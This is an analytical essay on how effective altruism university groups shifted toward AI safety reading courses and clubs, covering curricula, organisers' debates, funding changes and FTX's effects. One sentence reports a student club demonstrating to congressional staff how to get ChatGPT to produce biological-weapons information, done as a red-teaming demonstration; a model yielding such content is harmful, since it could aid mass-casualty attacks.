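The governance readings in Ngo's alignment course show how people in the field divided up the problem. In the main one, an essay, Allan Dafoe distinguished misuse, in which people use AI to do harm, from accidents, which include misalignment, and from structural risk, in which competition and other pressures cause harm that nobody intends. In another reading, Jesse Clifton treated governance as an attempt to prevent failures of cooperation and examined whether the parties could make credible promises. Ngo's selection was mostly about strategy and building the field. He sent participants who wanted to evaluate particular policies to the governance track.

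Columbia's EA group, CUEA, gave a simpler reason for including governance in its AI safety reading group. Its organisers wrote that building aligned AGI would be much easier if a single united body with plenty of time were doing it. Because several companies and governments are competing, a technical solution would not be enough unless they all had reason to use it.

### What went and what came in

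A student who took AISF instead of the EA fellowship missed most of the fellowship's first five weeks. AISF had no material on global health or animal welfare, and no exercise about giving money away. It also did not teach how to compare problems by importance, tractability and neglectedness. Pandemics and nuclear weapons came up in a late exercise, but only as examples of how well humanity had responded to large risks.

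The AI course left out almost all of the EA course's moral philosophy, which asked whom students should care about and how much. Ngo asked a narrower question, whether an AI should go by what a person says they want, what they think they want, or what they would think they want after much longer reflection. He also asked what it would mean to align an AI with a group. These are real philosophical problems, but a participant could discuss them at length without considering any obligation to strangers or to future people.

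The AI course had no counterpart to the EA course's week of criticism. CEA's session on AI had a separate list of readings by people who doubted the case for worrying about AI. Ngo included plenty of disagreement, but mostly among people who already took the danger seriously, such as the dispute between Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano over how suddenly AI would advance. Participants could still raise deeper doubts in discussion, and were invited to in several prompts.

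In exchange, they got a project and six or seven weeks on a subject that the EA course covered in one. For the project, a beginner could train a small neural network, and a more experienced participant could reproduce the results of a published paper. Others could summarise research or look for cases where a language model was able to do what its user wanted but did not. BlueDot Impact described the 2023 project as a chance to start putting ideas into practice or to gain skills for the next stage of a career. The EA course also finished with plans for the future, but students only had to write them in a worksheet.

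AISF also gave participants a better idea of where they might work. The 2022 syllabus had no map of employers, but it included a half-hour reading by Ngo on careers and a link to a longer list of funders and job openings. The research readings probably helped as much, because participants learned who was working on what. For example, OpenAI was working on human feedback and debate, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute on agent foundations. AISF was expanding on the career material in the EA course, whose session on AI included two career overviews.

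### Which premises did the course still need?

A course can leave out an idea and still depend on it. One test is whether the course would make sense to a participant who rejects that idea.

Someone who thinks that chickens don't matter, that nobody has a duty to give to charity, or that longtermism is wrong can take AISF without difficulty. Reward misspecification works the same way whatever anyone believes about future generations, and Jurkovic's case for worrying about AI did not depend on future generations. Columbia's organisers evidently agreed, because they made a ten-minute introduction to longtermism optional. They kept existential risk, and promised to begin with arguments for and against working on it.

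Longtermism matters more when the student compares AI safety with something else. Her donations could save between 40 and 67 lives. If a career in AI safety would reduce the chance of everyone dying by one in a billion, it would save eight of the eight billion people alive in expectation, so the donations would do more good. If the reduction were one in 100 million, the career would save 80 lives in expectation and do more good than the donations. Both reductions are invented, and nobody could measure a real one accurately enough to know which was closer. If she also counts all the people who might live in future, the career could do far more good than the donations in both cases. AISF could leave longtermism out because it did not ask her to make this comparison.

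The AI course did, however, rely on the premise that preventing an AI catastrophe is worth a large part of someone's working life. A participant who didn't accept this could still learn what goal misgeneralisation is, but would have little use for the careers reading. The organisers could mostly take the premise for granted because BlueDot Impact was most interested in applicants who were well placed to go into technical alignment research, such as software engineers. It still expected a quarter to a half of participants to have other backgrounds. Ngo did offer a way to question the premise. One option on the long list of projects was to choose a belief that affected whether the participant should research alignment at all, and review the evidence for it.

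The AI course used one part of the EA argument without naming it. Ngo told participants that their projects were particularly valuable because the field was so new and had so much left to explore. This is the argument from neglectedness, which fellows in the EA course studied in their fourth week and learned to weigh against importance and tractability. AISF participants got only the conclusion, so they had less reason to ask whether a new field with few jobs could use everyone who wanted to join it, a difficulty Bernardi had already admitted.

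## How did university groups and their funders move to AI safety?

Ngo's reading list was public, so a local group could find a few facilitators and run the course on campus, and students did not have to wait for the next online round. In 2022, most groups that ran AI safety activities were effective altruism clubs, and separate AI safety clubs mainly came later.

### The AI course inside effective altruism clubs

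A count from around mid-2022 found more than 80 university EA groups, but only 16 student groups with significant AI safety activity. The accompanying list has 17 names, and 14 of them are EA clubs, counting MIT's, which shared its entry with an AI safety club. The other three were a hub in Oxford, a group at the Montreal research institute Mila, and the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative. The author counted only groups he knew of, so there were probably more. By November 2022 his estimate had risen to about 30.

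Nine university groups ran Ngo's alignment course in the first half of 2022, and Columbia's EA club ran a reading group with its own syllabus. To run such a program, a club needed an application form, publicity among computer science students and a facilitator for every four to six participants. If nobody could facilitate, the club could spend a couple of hours advertising the online course instead.

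Georgia Tech's EA club, part of CEA's accelerator pilot, was six months old when it began its AI course in February 2022. The organisers offered a free copy of *Human Compatible*, Stuart Russell's book on AI risk, to anyone who filled in a one-minute interest form, and 33 people took part. About 30 of them had never been involved with the EA club, so the course was mostly reaching new people rather than taking students away from the introductory fellowship.

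The EA club at Imperial College London attracted a more specialised audience. Each week, 10 to 20 people, mostly master's and doctoral students in computing and AI, met to discuss AI safety papers. In February, 11 members went on a retreat to prepare entries for a research contest on how to get an AI system to reveal what it knows. The doctoral student who directed the group also gave a lecture on long-term AI risk in the university's AI ethics module.

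### Harvard and MIT

The Harvard AI Safety Team started in the spring of 2022, after a term of more general outreach on existential risk. Organisers had handed out copies of *The Precipice*, run reading groups and held weekly dinners. One of them then helped set up the team and wrote individually to people already known to be interested in AI safety, nearly all of whom joined. Members met for dinner on Monday evenings, spent about half the meeting silently reading papers, and then discussed them. The founders gave much of the credit to the earlier outreach, because they had found the people they invited through it.

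At the start of that autumn's term, about 15 Harvard and MIT students were meeting weekly to read alignment papers. Three months later there were two large organisations, the Harvard AI Safety Team and MIT AI Alignment. *Update on Harvard AI Safety Team and MIT AI Alignment* (2022) reports that more than 230 people applied for an introductory fellowship that Sam Marks adapted from AISF. About 130 enrolled, in 13 weekly groups, and about 60 were still attending when the organisers wrote the update.

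That is a little under half of those who enrolled. In the online AISF round of summer 2021, by contrast, most participants attended at least three-quarters of the discussions. The two measures are different, and the Harvard and MIT course was longer, but it does not seem to have retained people better than the online one did.

Marks replaced Ngo's seven meetings with ten longer, two-hour meetings, so that participants could do all the reading in the room, with food provided. The organisers reported that people understood the readings better and had much better discussions. If a reading did not work for the groups that met early in the week, the organisers tried to replace it before the later groups reached it.

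Besides the fellowship, the two clubs matched 20 students with research mentors, ran two AI governance groups (14 of the 15 participants stayed) and opened an office at Harvard. They also held two retreats for 85 people in total, with guests from OpenAI, Anthropic, Redwood Research and Open Philanthropy, among others. Kuhan Jeyapragasan, a former organiser of Stanford's EA group, helped organise the retreats.

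#### What the organisers thought worked

They gave much of the credit to recruiting through advanced computer science and mathematics classes and through personal messages from friends. They advertised alignment mainly as an interesting technical problem. They also valued their facilitators, nearly all of whom had done alignment research and most of whom were doctoral students. In the first public AISF round, by contrast, few facilitators were established researchers.

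More than a dozen organisers worked on the clubs for over ten hours a week, and several did so nearly full-time. The organisers acknowledged that smaller groups could not do the same, and said it had been important to make one or two programmes very good before adding others.

#### What went wrong

MIT's programmes lost participants at a much higher rate than Harvard's. The organisers did not publish separate figures and were still working out the cause. They suggested that the MIT programmes had started too late in the term, that fewer groups of friends had joined together, and that MIT students might dislike reading groups. MIT AI Alignment also had no office, so its meetings moved between classrooms. The lack of an office may have contributed, since the same people ran much the same course at Harvard, a couple of miles away, but too many other things differed to be sure.

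The organisers also regretted that the introductory course had crowded out other activities. They had planned to spend more of the term teaching machine-learning skills and supporting research, but changed their plans when they got more good applicants than they expected. As a result, MIT did not hold advanced meetings until late in the term, and the research programme did not start until late October. Most students did little research, and experienced members had too little to do.

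The introductory course had a similar problem on a smaller scale. Many participants said their favourite topic was recent interpretability work, but the course did not cover it until weeks seven and eight, after many others had left. The organisers planned to move the technical material earlier.

The introductory course was easier for other universities to copy than the research community around it. A student who had helped start a group at the University of Southern California that same term wrote that it faced many of the same challenges. The group wanted to offer research projects but had nobody with the research experience of Harvard's doctoral students. One of the Harvard and MIT organisers advised it to teach machine learning instead, because badly mentored projects could put students off AI safety altogether.

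### Georgia Tech and Buenos Aires

By the 2024–25 academic year, Georgia Tech had a separate club, the AI Safety Initiative. *Lessons from a year of university AI safety field building*, by Yixiong and Parv, describes a six-week fellowship condensed from BlueDot Impact's course. The fellowship received more than 160 applications in a year and ran 16 groups of six to eight students, compared with 33 participants in spring 2022.

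Over 90% of the club's organisers and engaged members had taken the fellowship, but fewer than 20% of its roughly 100 to 130 participants, or about 25 people at most, became engaged members. Yixiong and Parv still thought every AI safety club should run a fellowship, because they could invite its promising graduates to become organisers each term.

The club had long struggled to find research mentors because no professors were actively interested in AI safety. In April 2025 it tried using Georgia Tech faculty as mentors and experienced student organisers as research managers. More than 30 students responded, and six projects were under way that summer. Members also showed congressional staff in Washington how to get ChatGPT to produce information about biological weapons, which helped the club's reputation on campus.

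For the following year, the organisers planned to advertise less to undergraduates and do more with graduate students and university officials. They estimated that a good first-year student needed at least two years to learn enough for a job in industry, and they thought some of the dangers might arrive soon. An organiser at the University of Chicago disagreed. He thought student groups could do the most good if the dangers were at least five years away, and that students who were serious about acting sooner tended to drop out, as three at Chicago had done.

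A newer group at the University of Buenos Aires had fewer resources, but a faculty member sent emails for it and came to most of the sessions. The organisers also presented an AI safety paper at an existing AI reading club and handed out flyers in related classes. Most participants did the reading but almost nobody did the exercises, so the organisers split each session. People who had done the work went straight to open questions while the others heard a short summary. One regular participant was a physics professor who had come to learn about reducing bias in her research.

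### Mentoring moves out of CEA

AI safety clubs still relied on organisations set up to support EA groups, even as they became more independent. In the 2023–24 academic year, CEA tried pairing AI safety organisers with experienced mentors through its programme for EA organisers. It also invited AI safety organisers to its events for student organisers.

In the spring of 2024, CEA announced that it would turn this support into a separate organisation and advertised for a co-founder. It had already hired Agustín Covarrubias to lead the project. CEA explained that AI safety groups had mostly copied EA groups, and that early evidence suggested not all of the EA model suited them. It also thought that an independent organisation could reach a wider range of organisers, since AI safety groups did not need to be connected to EA.

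The result was Kairos, a non-profit that began in mid-2024. When Kairos announced its launch, it took over the mentoring programme and another called SPAR, in which beginners work with AI safety researchers on three-month projects. Most of the organisers who entered the mentoring programme kept a mentor for the whole term. Longterm Wiki's *Kairos Project*, a copy of Open Philanthropy's grant record, lists a grant of $886,285 in October 2024.

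### The money divides

Mentoring was already separate when the funding changed. CEA made the grants to EA student groups until 2022, when Open Philanthropy took over with the University Organizer Fellowship. This was a grant programme rather than a course, and it paid organisers for their time and covered expenses such as food, posters and retreats.

| Period | Funder of EA student groups | Funder of AI safety student groups |
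|---|---|---|
| 2022 to 2024 | Open Philanthropy, with some expenses from CEA | Open Philanthropy |
| January to July 2025 | CEA | Open Philanthropy |
| From July 2025 | CEA | Kairos |

According to Open Philanthropy's *University Organizer Fellowship*, the programme gave about $6.8 million from 2022 to 2024 to organisers in more than 100 places, from Harvard to Lupane State University in Zimbabwe. The groups could focus on EA, longtermism, rationality or a particular cause, so the whole amount shouldn't be counted as AI safety funding. Most entries name only a university, while eight name an EA group and two name an AI group, so they don't show how the money was divided.

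#### Effective altruism groups go to CEA

On 10 December 2024, Open Philanthropy announced that it would stop accepting applications from EA groups at the end of the month and that CEA would resume funding them. *Upcoming changes to Open Philanthropy's university group funding* (Rose 2024) gave mainly administrative reasons. Small grants to student groups took a lot of attention to do well, while CEA already mentored organisers and knew more about what was happening on campuses. Good Ventures, which provided most of the money Open Philanthropy distributed, also wanted to concentrate on fewer strategies, though it was not withdrawing from EA student groups.

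Open Philanthropy kept AI safety groups in the programme, where they made up the vast majority of the non-EA groups. But it stopped paying new undergraduate organisers of any group. Until then, undergraduate organisers in the United States had typically received $21 to $27 an hour. In Open Philanthropy's surveys, organisers said the stipends had made them more motivated and effective, and that they had spent more hours on their groups as a result. They also said other students often viewed the payments somewhat negatively. Rose called the decision difficult, but thought students who were already explaining unusual ideas should not also have to defend being paid for it.

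Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone Infrastructure, which hosts online forums on AI and rationality, objected in the comments. He argued that if the stipends were good value, giving them up to look frugal was a waste of money and an odd lesson from clubs that teach people to compare costs and benefits. Another commenter replied that organisers' main job is to attract people to altruism, and paying them might make this harder. The surveys could not settle the matter because they recorded what organisers thought of their own work, not how many students joined or stayed away.

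Others worried about who could afford to organise without pay. One EA organiser, replying to CEA's account of the changes, said that her grant was the most important thing that allowed her to start a group, and that without it she would probably have needed a job. Another commenter guessed that few organisers were in that position, but nobody had figures.

EA and AI safety groups now had different funding terms. In January 2025, Open Philanthropy clarified that it would still pay graduate students to organise AI safety groups. CEA had taken over the salaries of two full-time EA organisers, but it had no system for paying part-time ones and was still considering whether to create one. CEA also covered expenses under detailed guidelines, whereas Open Philanthropy's money had been more flexible. So a graduate student who wanted to be paid for organising a few hours a week had a reason to choose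 an AI safety group, even though Rose had said that Open Philanthropy valued student groups as much as before.

#### AI safety groups go to Kairos

For the next several months, Open Philanthropy ran a smaller programme for groups concerned with global catastrophic risks. Groups focused on AI, biosecurity or forecasting could apply. Applicants commonly requested $2,000 to $10,000 a year for expenses.

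In July 2025, Open Philanthropy closed this programme too and handed the funding of most AI safety groups to Kairos. It again said that it preferred to have other organisations handle small grants, and that until then there had been no clear candidate for these. It considered Kairos's team strong and thought organisers would benefit from more active support than it had given them. It also said that its view of the value of student groups had not changed.

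*Introducing the Pathfinder Fellowship* (Covarrubias and Topaz, 2025) announced the new programme on 22 July. The programme combined the mentoring that CEA had provided with the funding that Open Philanthropy had provided. Each group received $500 to start with, then drew up a budget for longer-term funding with its mentor's help. Organisers of groups without a legal entity got a payment card with a spending limit, so they did not have to receive the money in their own bank accounts and deal with the tax. Selected graduate students could still receive a stipend. Experienced organisers who did not need a mentor could apply for funding alone.

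Covarrubias and Topaz expected groups to receive about as much as before and to face a similar standard for admission. But Pathfinder was narrower, accepting only groups focused on AI safety or policy and directing EA groups to CEA. In a later call for applications, Kairos also included groups working on AI security and AI welfare, and asked that organisers be able to explain the main concerns about AI risk to a beginner. In autumn 2025, Kairos had 65 Pathfinder Fellows at 51 universities in 11 countries.

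### Fifty million dollars for Kairos

By early September 2026, Kairos (2026) had raised $50 million for two years from Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. This is better evidence than the funder's earlier assurances that it still valued this kind of work. However, besides student groups, the money covered SPAR, career workshops, a residency for people in non-research roles, a database of job candidates and a planned incubator for new organisations. Kairos did not say how much would go to Pathfinder, so the sum cannot be compared with the $6.8 million that organisers received between 2022 and 2024.

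Pathfinder had by then grown from 15 organisers a term to more than 100. Kairos had done this with few staff, only three in January 2026, by funding groups and pairing their organisers with other organisers. It now planned to hire a team for student groups, fund regional organisers who would each help several groups, start new groups at leading universities, and arrange residencies where organisers could learn from one another.

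Part of the reason was that Kairos had become more optimistic about how quickly young people could contribute. It had once expected its most promising participants to need one to three years before they made a difference, and had considered moving away from early-career work, but it now estimated five to nine months. Georgia Tech's organisers, however, had decided to advertise less to undergraduates partly because training them took too long. Kairos was describing roughly the top 30% of the organisers in Pathfinder and the top 10% of SPAR participants, while Georgia Tech was thinking about ordinary first-year students, so the two judgements don't quite contradict each other. But Kairos based its estimate on observing people it had selected, and it expected some of them to move unusually fast.

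### Where there was still no group

A survey of organisers estimated that there were about 70 university AI safety groups in 2024. In autumn 2025, Kairos claimed to have helped the global network grow "from a few dozen to nearly 100" within a year of its founding. These figures are hard to reconcile unless Kairos's starting point included only groups it supported. Its mentoring programme had worked with organisers at over 35 universities before the programme became Pathfinder. The estimates also use different definitions: in 2022, an EA club with a busy AI reading group counted as an AI safety group, while the later figures mostly describe separate clubs. The number of groups did grow from 16, but some of that growth may reflect EA clubs' AI activities moving into separate clubs.

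Most of the groups were in the United States, but on 16 July 2026 the AI Safety Seeding Initiative's *Help us launch AI safety university groups by referring potential founders* reported that only 37 of the top 100 US universities had one. The initiative, which Kairos funds, looks for students who could start a group and offers to do some of the early organising for them. Its organisers believe that most of these universities already have capable founders who have been put off by the work, or by having to become "the AI safety person" on campus.

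The initiative's list of priority universities includes Duke, Swarthmore and Williams, all of which had introductory EA fellowships in 2021. No AI safety club had taken the fellowship's place at any of the three, whether or not the fellowship was still running. The list also includes New York University, whose EA club had run AI safety activities in 2022, and the University of Southern California, where the student who wrote to the Harvard and MIT organisers had helped start a group that same year. A group can disappear within a few years if its student organisers graduate without successors. Yixiong and Parv recommended writing down contacts and instructions for the next organisers.

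## Why did organisers favour AI safety courses, and what were the objections?

Some organisers preferred AI safety courses well before their funders separated the two kinds of group. *AI safety university groups*, a 2022 post, argued that the courses reached many students whom general EA outreach missed. Most computer science students thought "effective altruism" sounded unrelated to AI. The post still advised organisers not to worry much about which club ran the course.

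In June 2023, two experienced organisers published companion pieces on choosing between EA and AI safety groups. Jeyapragasan, the former Stanford organiser who had helped set up MIT AI Alignment, argued for putting more resources into AI safety groups. Jessica McCurdy, who led CEA's work with university groups, explained why an organiser might stay with EA. Both wrote for people who thought AI might well be the most important problem, and neither wanted either kind of group to disappear.

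### The case for AI safety groups

Jeyapragasan's main evidence came from MIT, where AI safety programmes had received about five times as many applications as EA programmes for a similar amount of outreach. The gap was wider among applicants with relevant backgrounds. Around two dozen students who had excelled in international competitions or done significant research took part in the AI programmes, but very few took part in the EA ones. He thought the ratios at Harvard, Stanford and Cambridge were similar but slightly smaller. A reader at Carnegie Mellon also reported strong interest in AI safety there, and little overlap between the people who attended AI and EA events.

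He also thought AI groups were better for the people running them. An AI safety organiser has to learn the subject, which is useful for later research or policy work, while an EA organiser can become good at running a club without learning much about any one problem. Graduate students and professors also had more reason to attend a meeting about their own field, and in his experience they had been much more involved in AI groups.

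The name "effective altruism" was another problem. Jeyapragasan thought it failed to convey what was most interesting about the ideas, and recent scandals had damaged it. The name also made spending harder to defend, because paid organisers, rented offices and retreats at large venues look stranger in a club devoted to altruism than in one devoted to a technical field.

Students could join an AI group without caring equally about everyone, including people not yet born. Jeyapragasan had the impression that many people working full-time on AI risk were not mainly motivated by that kind of concern. A reader asked what else could motivate them, apart from fear for themselves and their families. Jurkovic's estimate of a young person's chance of dying from AI suggests that this fear might be enough to get someone interested.

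Concern for one's own survival is a weaker reason to choose a career, as Jeyapragasan acknowledged. A career that saved 80 lives in expectation by making a catastrophe slightly less likely would improve the worker's own chance of survival by only one in 100 million. Someone who cared only about their own survival could reasonably choose a different career.

He expected AI groups to keep some EA thinking anyway. Members still had to choose between technical research, government policy, work inside AI companies and public communication, and could compare these by how much each would reduce the risk. However, this only compares options within AI safety, not AI with other problems.

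### How good was the MIT evidence?

The MIT ratio is limited evidence. Jeyapragasan had helped run the AI programmes and called the evidence anecdotal. He gave no totals, so five to one could mean 500 applications against 100, or 50 against 10. MIT is also an unusually technical university, so its students may not be representative.

"Similar" outreach could still have reached different people. The AI programmes recruited through advanced classes and friends, which would attract technically skilled students almost regardless of what the course taught. The comparison of backgrounds also favoured the AI programmes if "relevant" meant relevant to AI, because an economics student who might have done excellent work on global health would presumably not have counted.

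The number of applications also doesn't show how many people stayed, and retention had been a particular weakness of MIT's AI programmes. But the AI course had five times as many applicants, so the EA course would have had to keep five times as large a share of its own to match it. That is unlikely, so the AI course probably finished with more people. This doesn't show what they did afterwards, and Jeyapragasan himself was not confident that early signs of success would lead to lasting effects.

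Finally, public interest in AI rose sharply during that academic year. Jeyapragasan did not separate applications made before ChatGPT's release from those made after it, so the ratio may partly reflect that rise.

### McCurdy's case for staying with EA

McCurdy presented the choice as a range from pure EA to pure AI safety, and said she was fairly confused about where an organiser should stand. Her first consideration was personal fit, because someone who is strongly motivated to do good may not find machine learning fascinating and could struggle to lead students who do. An excellent EA group might therefore send more people into AI safety than a mediocre AI group, and might also find someone better suited to starting the AI group.

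EA groups also had a longer track record than AI safety groups. Almost everyone at a summit where she presented these ideas had been influenced by an EA group, though this is weak evidence because the summit was for university group organisers. Her doubts about the AI groups were stronger. Their success stories were only about a year old and came from top universities with very capable organisers and a lot of money. Groups without these advantages might not do as well, and the next organisers might have different aims.

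Some of the early groups lasted. MIT AI Alignment (MAIA) took applications for another eight-week introductory course in September 2026. But the early activity at New York University and the University of Southern California apparently did not last, so McCurdy was right that success at Harvard and MIT did not guarantee success elsewhere.

She also thought AI safety groups could crowd out EA groups. Universities used to have separate groups for 80,000 Hours and for Giving What We Can, which asks people to pledge part of their income to charity, and EA groups had crowded out almost all of them. An organiser who wanted both EA and AI safety groups to exist might have to work to prevent this from happening again.

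Another reason to keep EA groups is that opinions about which problems and skills matter most can change quickly, and a general group can change direction more easily than a specialised one. A reader of Jeyapragasan's piece asked what would happen to EA if it committed itself to AI and the danger turned out to be overblown. Another reader replied that Jeyapragasan was only proposing a marginal shift. That is a fair answer to the worry about full commitment, but a series of small shifts could still leave very few organisers working on anything else.

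McCurdy was unsure whether AI safety needed undergraduate clubs. She started from the kinds of people the field lacked and arrived at other ways to find them: worldwide talent searches for theorists, doctoral programmes for senior researchers, and networks of consultants for project managers. She thought a social community made more sense for EA, because it was a broad way of thinking about how to live.

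*AI safety groups should imitate career development clubs* proposed instead to keep the clubs but change what they did. It argued that machine-learning students probably want projects and skills more than discussions, so groups should stop copying the reading-group format. Organisers at the University of Southern California were trying a curriculum full of technical projects, which attracted 30 students with strong machine-learning backgrounds in its first semester.

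McCurdy's rough guess was that it would be good if, within a year or two, the top five to 15 universities for AI had both well-developed AI safety groups and EA groups that concentrated on comparing problems. AI safety groups later spread to many more universities.

### Could the groups speed up AI?

McCurdy revived the worry that AI courses would lead some students to help build more powerful AI. She guessed that market pressure already mattered far more than student groups, but was less sure that this applied to AGI.

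Jeyapragasan also worried that past writing and recruitment about alignment might have accelerated AI more than they had made it safer. But by 2023 so many people wanted to build AGI that he considered the remaining harm small. He guessed that recruitment could be worthwhile even if it produced more than ten ordinary capabilities researchers, who make AI more powerful, for every ordinary safety researcher.

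Jeyapragasan's threshold partly follows from how small the safety field was, though it sounds reckless. One reader put the existing ratio of capabilities to safety researchers at roughly 20 to one. If there were 2,000 capabilities researchers and 100 safety researchers, adding ten to the first group and one to the second would improve the ratio slightly, to 19.9 to one. However, the extra ten might bring dangerous systems closer, so the threshold is only plausible if AI companies would otherwise have hired similar people.

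Nobody knew how much student AI safety groups contributed to safety relative to capabilities. One participant in the discussion guessed that they contributed about 20 times as much to safety, but did not really trust the number. Another would have been surprised if the ratio were even half that. Several people knew of students who had become interested in AI safety and then taken or applied for capabilities jobs, sometimes because they could not find safety ones. The groups were too new for data to settle the question, since most of their effects on careers would take several years to appear.

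### "University EA Groups Need Fixing"

Jeyapragasan's case suggested that EA groups were a weak way to recruit people to AI safety, but that summer a former president of Columbia's EA club complained that these groups were too good at recruiting people to it.

In *University EA Groups Need Fixing*, he described joining Columbia's introductory fellowship as a first-year student and loving it. Three months later, EA organisations flew him to San Francisco for a conference and a retreat. At the retreat, almost everyone told him that AI safety was the most important problem, often using ideas he had never heard of. He nodded along and went home convinced. Several months later, after rereading some criticism of EA, he concluded that he had been duped. He had noticed that people welcomed his concern about AI without asking for reasons, but expected him to justify his doubts.

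He then treated other students in a similar way. In the last week of a fellowship he facilitated, he asked five participants which problem was most pressing. One chose climate change, two chose global health and two chose AI safety. Neither of the last two had a background in AI. He spent his time encouraging those two to apply for conferences, workshops and advanced fellowships, and did not follow up with the other three.

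He also parodied the fellowship week by week. In his version, it covered charity and animals, then the possible end of the world, and then students were told that AI would kill everyone and that they should work on it. In the week set aside for students' own opinions, the facilitator lectured anyone who disagreed. He admitted exaggerating, and suspected that he overestimated how much facilitators influenced people. He knew Columbia's group best and had spoken to organisers at other selective American universities.

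Two out of five fellows choosing AI is poor evidence of groupthink, as one reader pointed out, and the other three had resisted whatever pressure there was. The facilitator's own conversion happened at the retreat, not in the fellowship, and McCurdy's 2020 survey had not found a significant shift towards AI either. The facilitator's choice of whom to follow up with after the course is more telling. If a facilitator follows up only with the two people who chose AI, every new member from that round will favour AI, even if the course changed nobody's mind, and those members will probably run the next fellowship.

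#### The replies

The philosopher Will MacAskill apologised for the experience and said he had also felt social pressure to hold particular beliefs. He thought local groups were especially vulnerable because they can count new AI safety researchers much more easily than people who have thought hard and reached their own conclusions. He mainly suggested that AI safety should have its own movement. He feared it would otherwise end up "eating EA", which would be a major loss if AI progress slowed, the problem stopped being neglected or the case for AI safety proved wrong.

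Another reader, who prioritised AI for EA reasons, thought it would be a mistake to push such people out of the movement. This reader wanted more investment in EA's fundamentals instead, and gave the example of workshops at the Center for Applied Rationality, which teaches reasoning skills. The workshops deliberately used an intense atmosphere to make people receptive to new ideas. Many of the staff were convinced that AI was dangerous, but the reader had never heard them tell participants to apply the techniques to it.

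McCurdy replied that her team already looked for this problem. Its most common reason for refusing to support a group was that the organisers agreed with EA ideas without understanding the arguments for and against them. She defended retreats because they gave students time to think about large questions, but encouraged people to keep friends outside EA who could challenge them. A member of CEA's virtual programmes team was planning changes to the curriculum but guessed that much of the trouble came from how people treated one another, which new readings would not fix.

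Others questioned the complaint. One asked why students needed a background in AI to prioritise it, since nobody expects people who prioritise climate change to have a degree in climate science. An organiser at the University of Waterloo, in Canada, had seen none of these problems. The organiser's group ran no introductory fellowship, paid nobody and helped students with projects such as a cheap air purifier. A facilitator of CEA's online course thought its participants felt less pressure than those in campus groups because they had no local community to impress.

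Another reader argued that AI should dominate EA if it was where people could do the most good. That could justify spending more on AI, but it does not address the complaint that groups invited students to find their own answer and then rewarded one in particular. Some students had evidently noticed this. One organiser felt sure, without having tested it, that they could get money from CEA by falsely claiming to prioritise AI. Another reader recalled a new member who said they "should" think AI safety was the top problem but, when asked what they actually thought, said mental health.

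### Did an openly AI-focused course solve the problem?

An AI safety course avoids the most obvious way of misleading applicants, which is to tell them that malaria and AI are equally open choices and then reward those who pick AI. Applicants know what the course is about, and students who want to compare problems can go elsewhere.

However, the 2022 post advised organisers to leave "artificial general intelligence" and "existential risk" out of their publicity so that the course would seem more mainstream. It suggested that many students would sign up just to learn about deep learning. The emphasis on catastrophe could still surprise these students, much as the focus on AI surprised fellows who had joined to learn about charity.

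AI safety courses can create social pressure too. *Ideas for improving epistemics in AI safety outreach*, from August 2023, warned that people who want to increase the number of AI safety workers have little incentive to check whether their arguments are sound. Many people running AI safety programmes were not experts in AI safety or machine learning. AI groups also held retreats, and organisers at Harvard and MIT gave special attention to their most engaged and skilled participants. This was a sensible use of the organisers' time, but it could select for agreement in the same way as the follow-up at Columbia.

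Both sides of the June exchange expected AI groups to be worse than EA groups at teaching careful reasoning. McCurdy pointed out that it was built into the EA curriculum but not the AI one, and that even EA groups were not especially good at it. Jeyapragasan had found that AI groups emphasised it less and that emphasising it there felt slightly unnatural. He still thought it important, because AI safety is confusing and researchers get little feedback on whether they are right.

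According to *AI safety university organizing*, some later organisers gave up a plan to write a joint guide because they feared a "knowledge cascade", in which groups copy one another's conclusions without checking them. They asked organisers at 11 universities to write separate accounts first, and received seven.

The AI course therefore avoided misleading students about the choice on offer, at least when its advertising was clear, but largely by removing the choice. How much this mattered depends on how seriously fellows had compared problems before, and the former president thought hardly anyone at Columbia had. But the EA course at least gave sceptical students several alternatives and a week of criticism to point to, whereas students in an AI course who doubted that AI was the most important problem had to raise alternatives that the course did not cover.

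### Did FTX and ChatGPT cause the change?

Two events in November 2022 might explain why organisers turned from EA to AI safety. FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange, went bankrupt on the 11th. Many people had expected its charitable foundation to become one of EA's biggest funders. ChatGPT appeared at the end of the month.

The change began before either event, since AISF, the university groups that ran it in early 2022 and the Harvard AI Safety Team were all older. The team's founder, Alexander Davies, told Nyandoro in *Undergraduates Ramp Up Harvard AI Safety Team Amid Concerns Over Increasingly Powerful AI Models* that he decided to start it after coming across arguments about AI risk while doing machine-learning research. The Harvard and MIT introductory course reached its eighth week around the end of November, so most of its participants must have applied before FTX failed.

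#### FTX

FTX's collapse did little visible damage to EA's image among students. *How has FTX's collapse affected public perception of EA?*, from June 2023, reported interviews at universities between November 2022 and February 2023. Of 233 students who had encountered EA, only 13 mentioned FTX or its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried. University organisers rated their worry about their group's image at 3.8 out of 10 on average, and the only two who mentioned FTX said they had seen no effect from it.

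The interviews may have missed some of the harm. Interviewers asked what students thought EA meant and where they first heard of it, so a student who now thought less of EA had no particular reason to mention FTX. But Jeyapragasan had also expected more damage than he saw. Most students he met saw FTX as an example of cryptocurrency going wrong, and many others had no opinion of EA to change. Even in 2025, the research organisation Rethink Priorities estimated that only 1–2% of US adults were genuinely aware of EA, although awareness was higher at elite universities.

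People already in EA reacted much more strongly. In a December 2022 survey, over 30% said they had substantially lost trust in EA's public figures or leaders. *How has FTX's collapse impacted EA?* (2023) also found changes in behaviour. The EA Newsletter went from gaining about 290 subscribers a month to losing about 150. New pledges to Giving What We Can fell by around 70%, and CEA's virtual programmes generally had fewer participants in 2023 than in 2022. In the Netherlands, the number of people completing introductory fellowships at universities fell from about 291 in 2022 to about 212 in 2023.

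The timing suggests that FTX contributed, but the 2023 analysis deliberately drew no conclusion about the causes. Lost funding, distrust of leaders and disillusionment with EA ideas could all have reduced the numbers. Publicity for MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future* had also made the autumn of 2022 unusually busy. At 80,000 Hours, several measures dipped in the first half of 2023 but recovered in the third quarter, and the organisation thought low marketing spending had contributed to the dip.

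FTX probably affected organisers more than new students. A computer science student who had never heard of EA would not avoid it because of FTX, but an organiser naming a club might prefer a name without the association. One person at an EA organisation said that friendly organisations had refused to be publicly linked with theirs because of its EA branding.

#### ChatGPT

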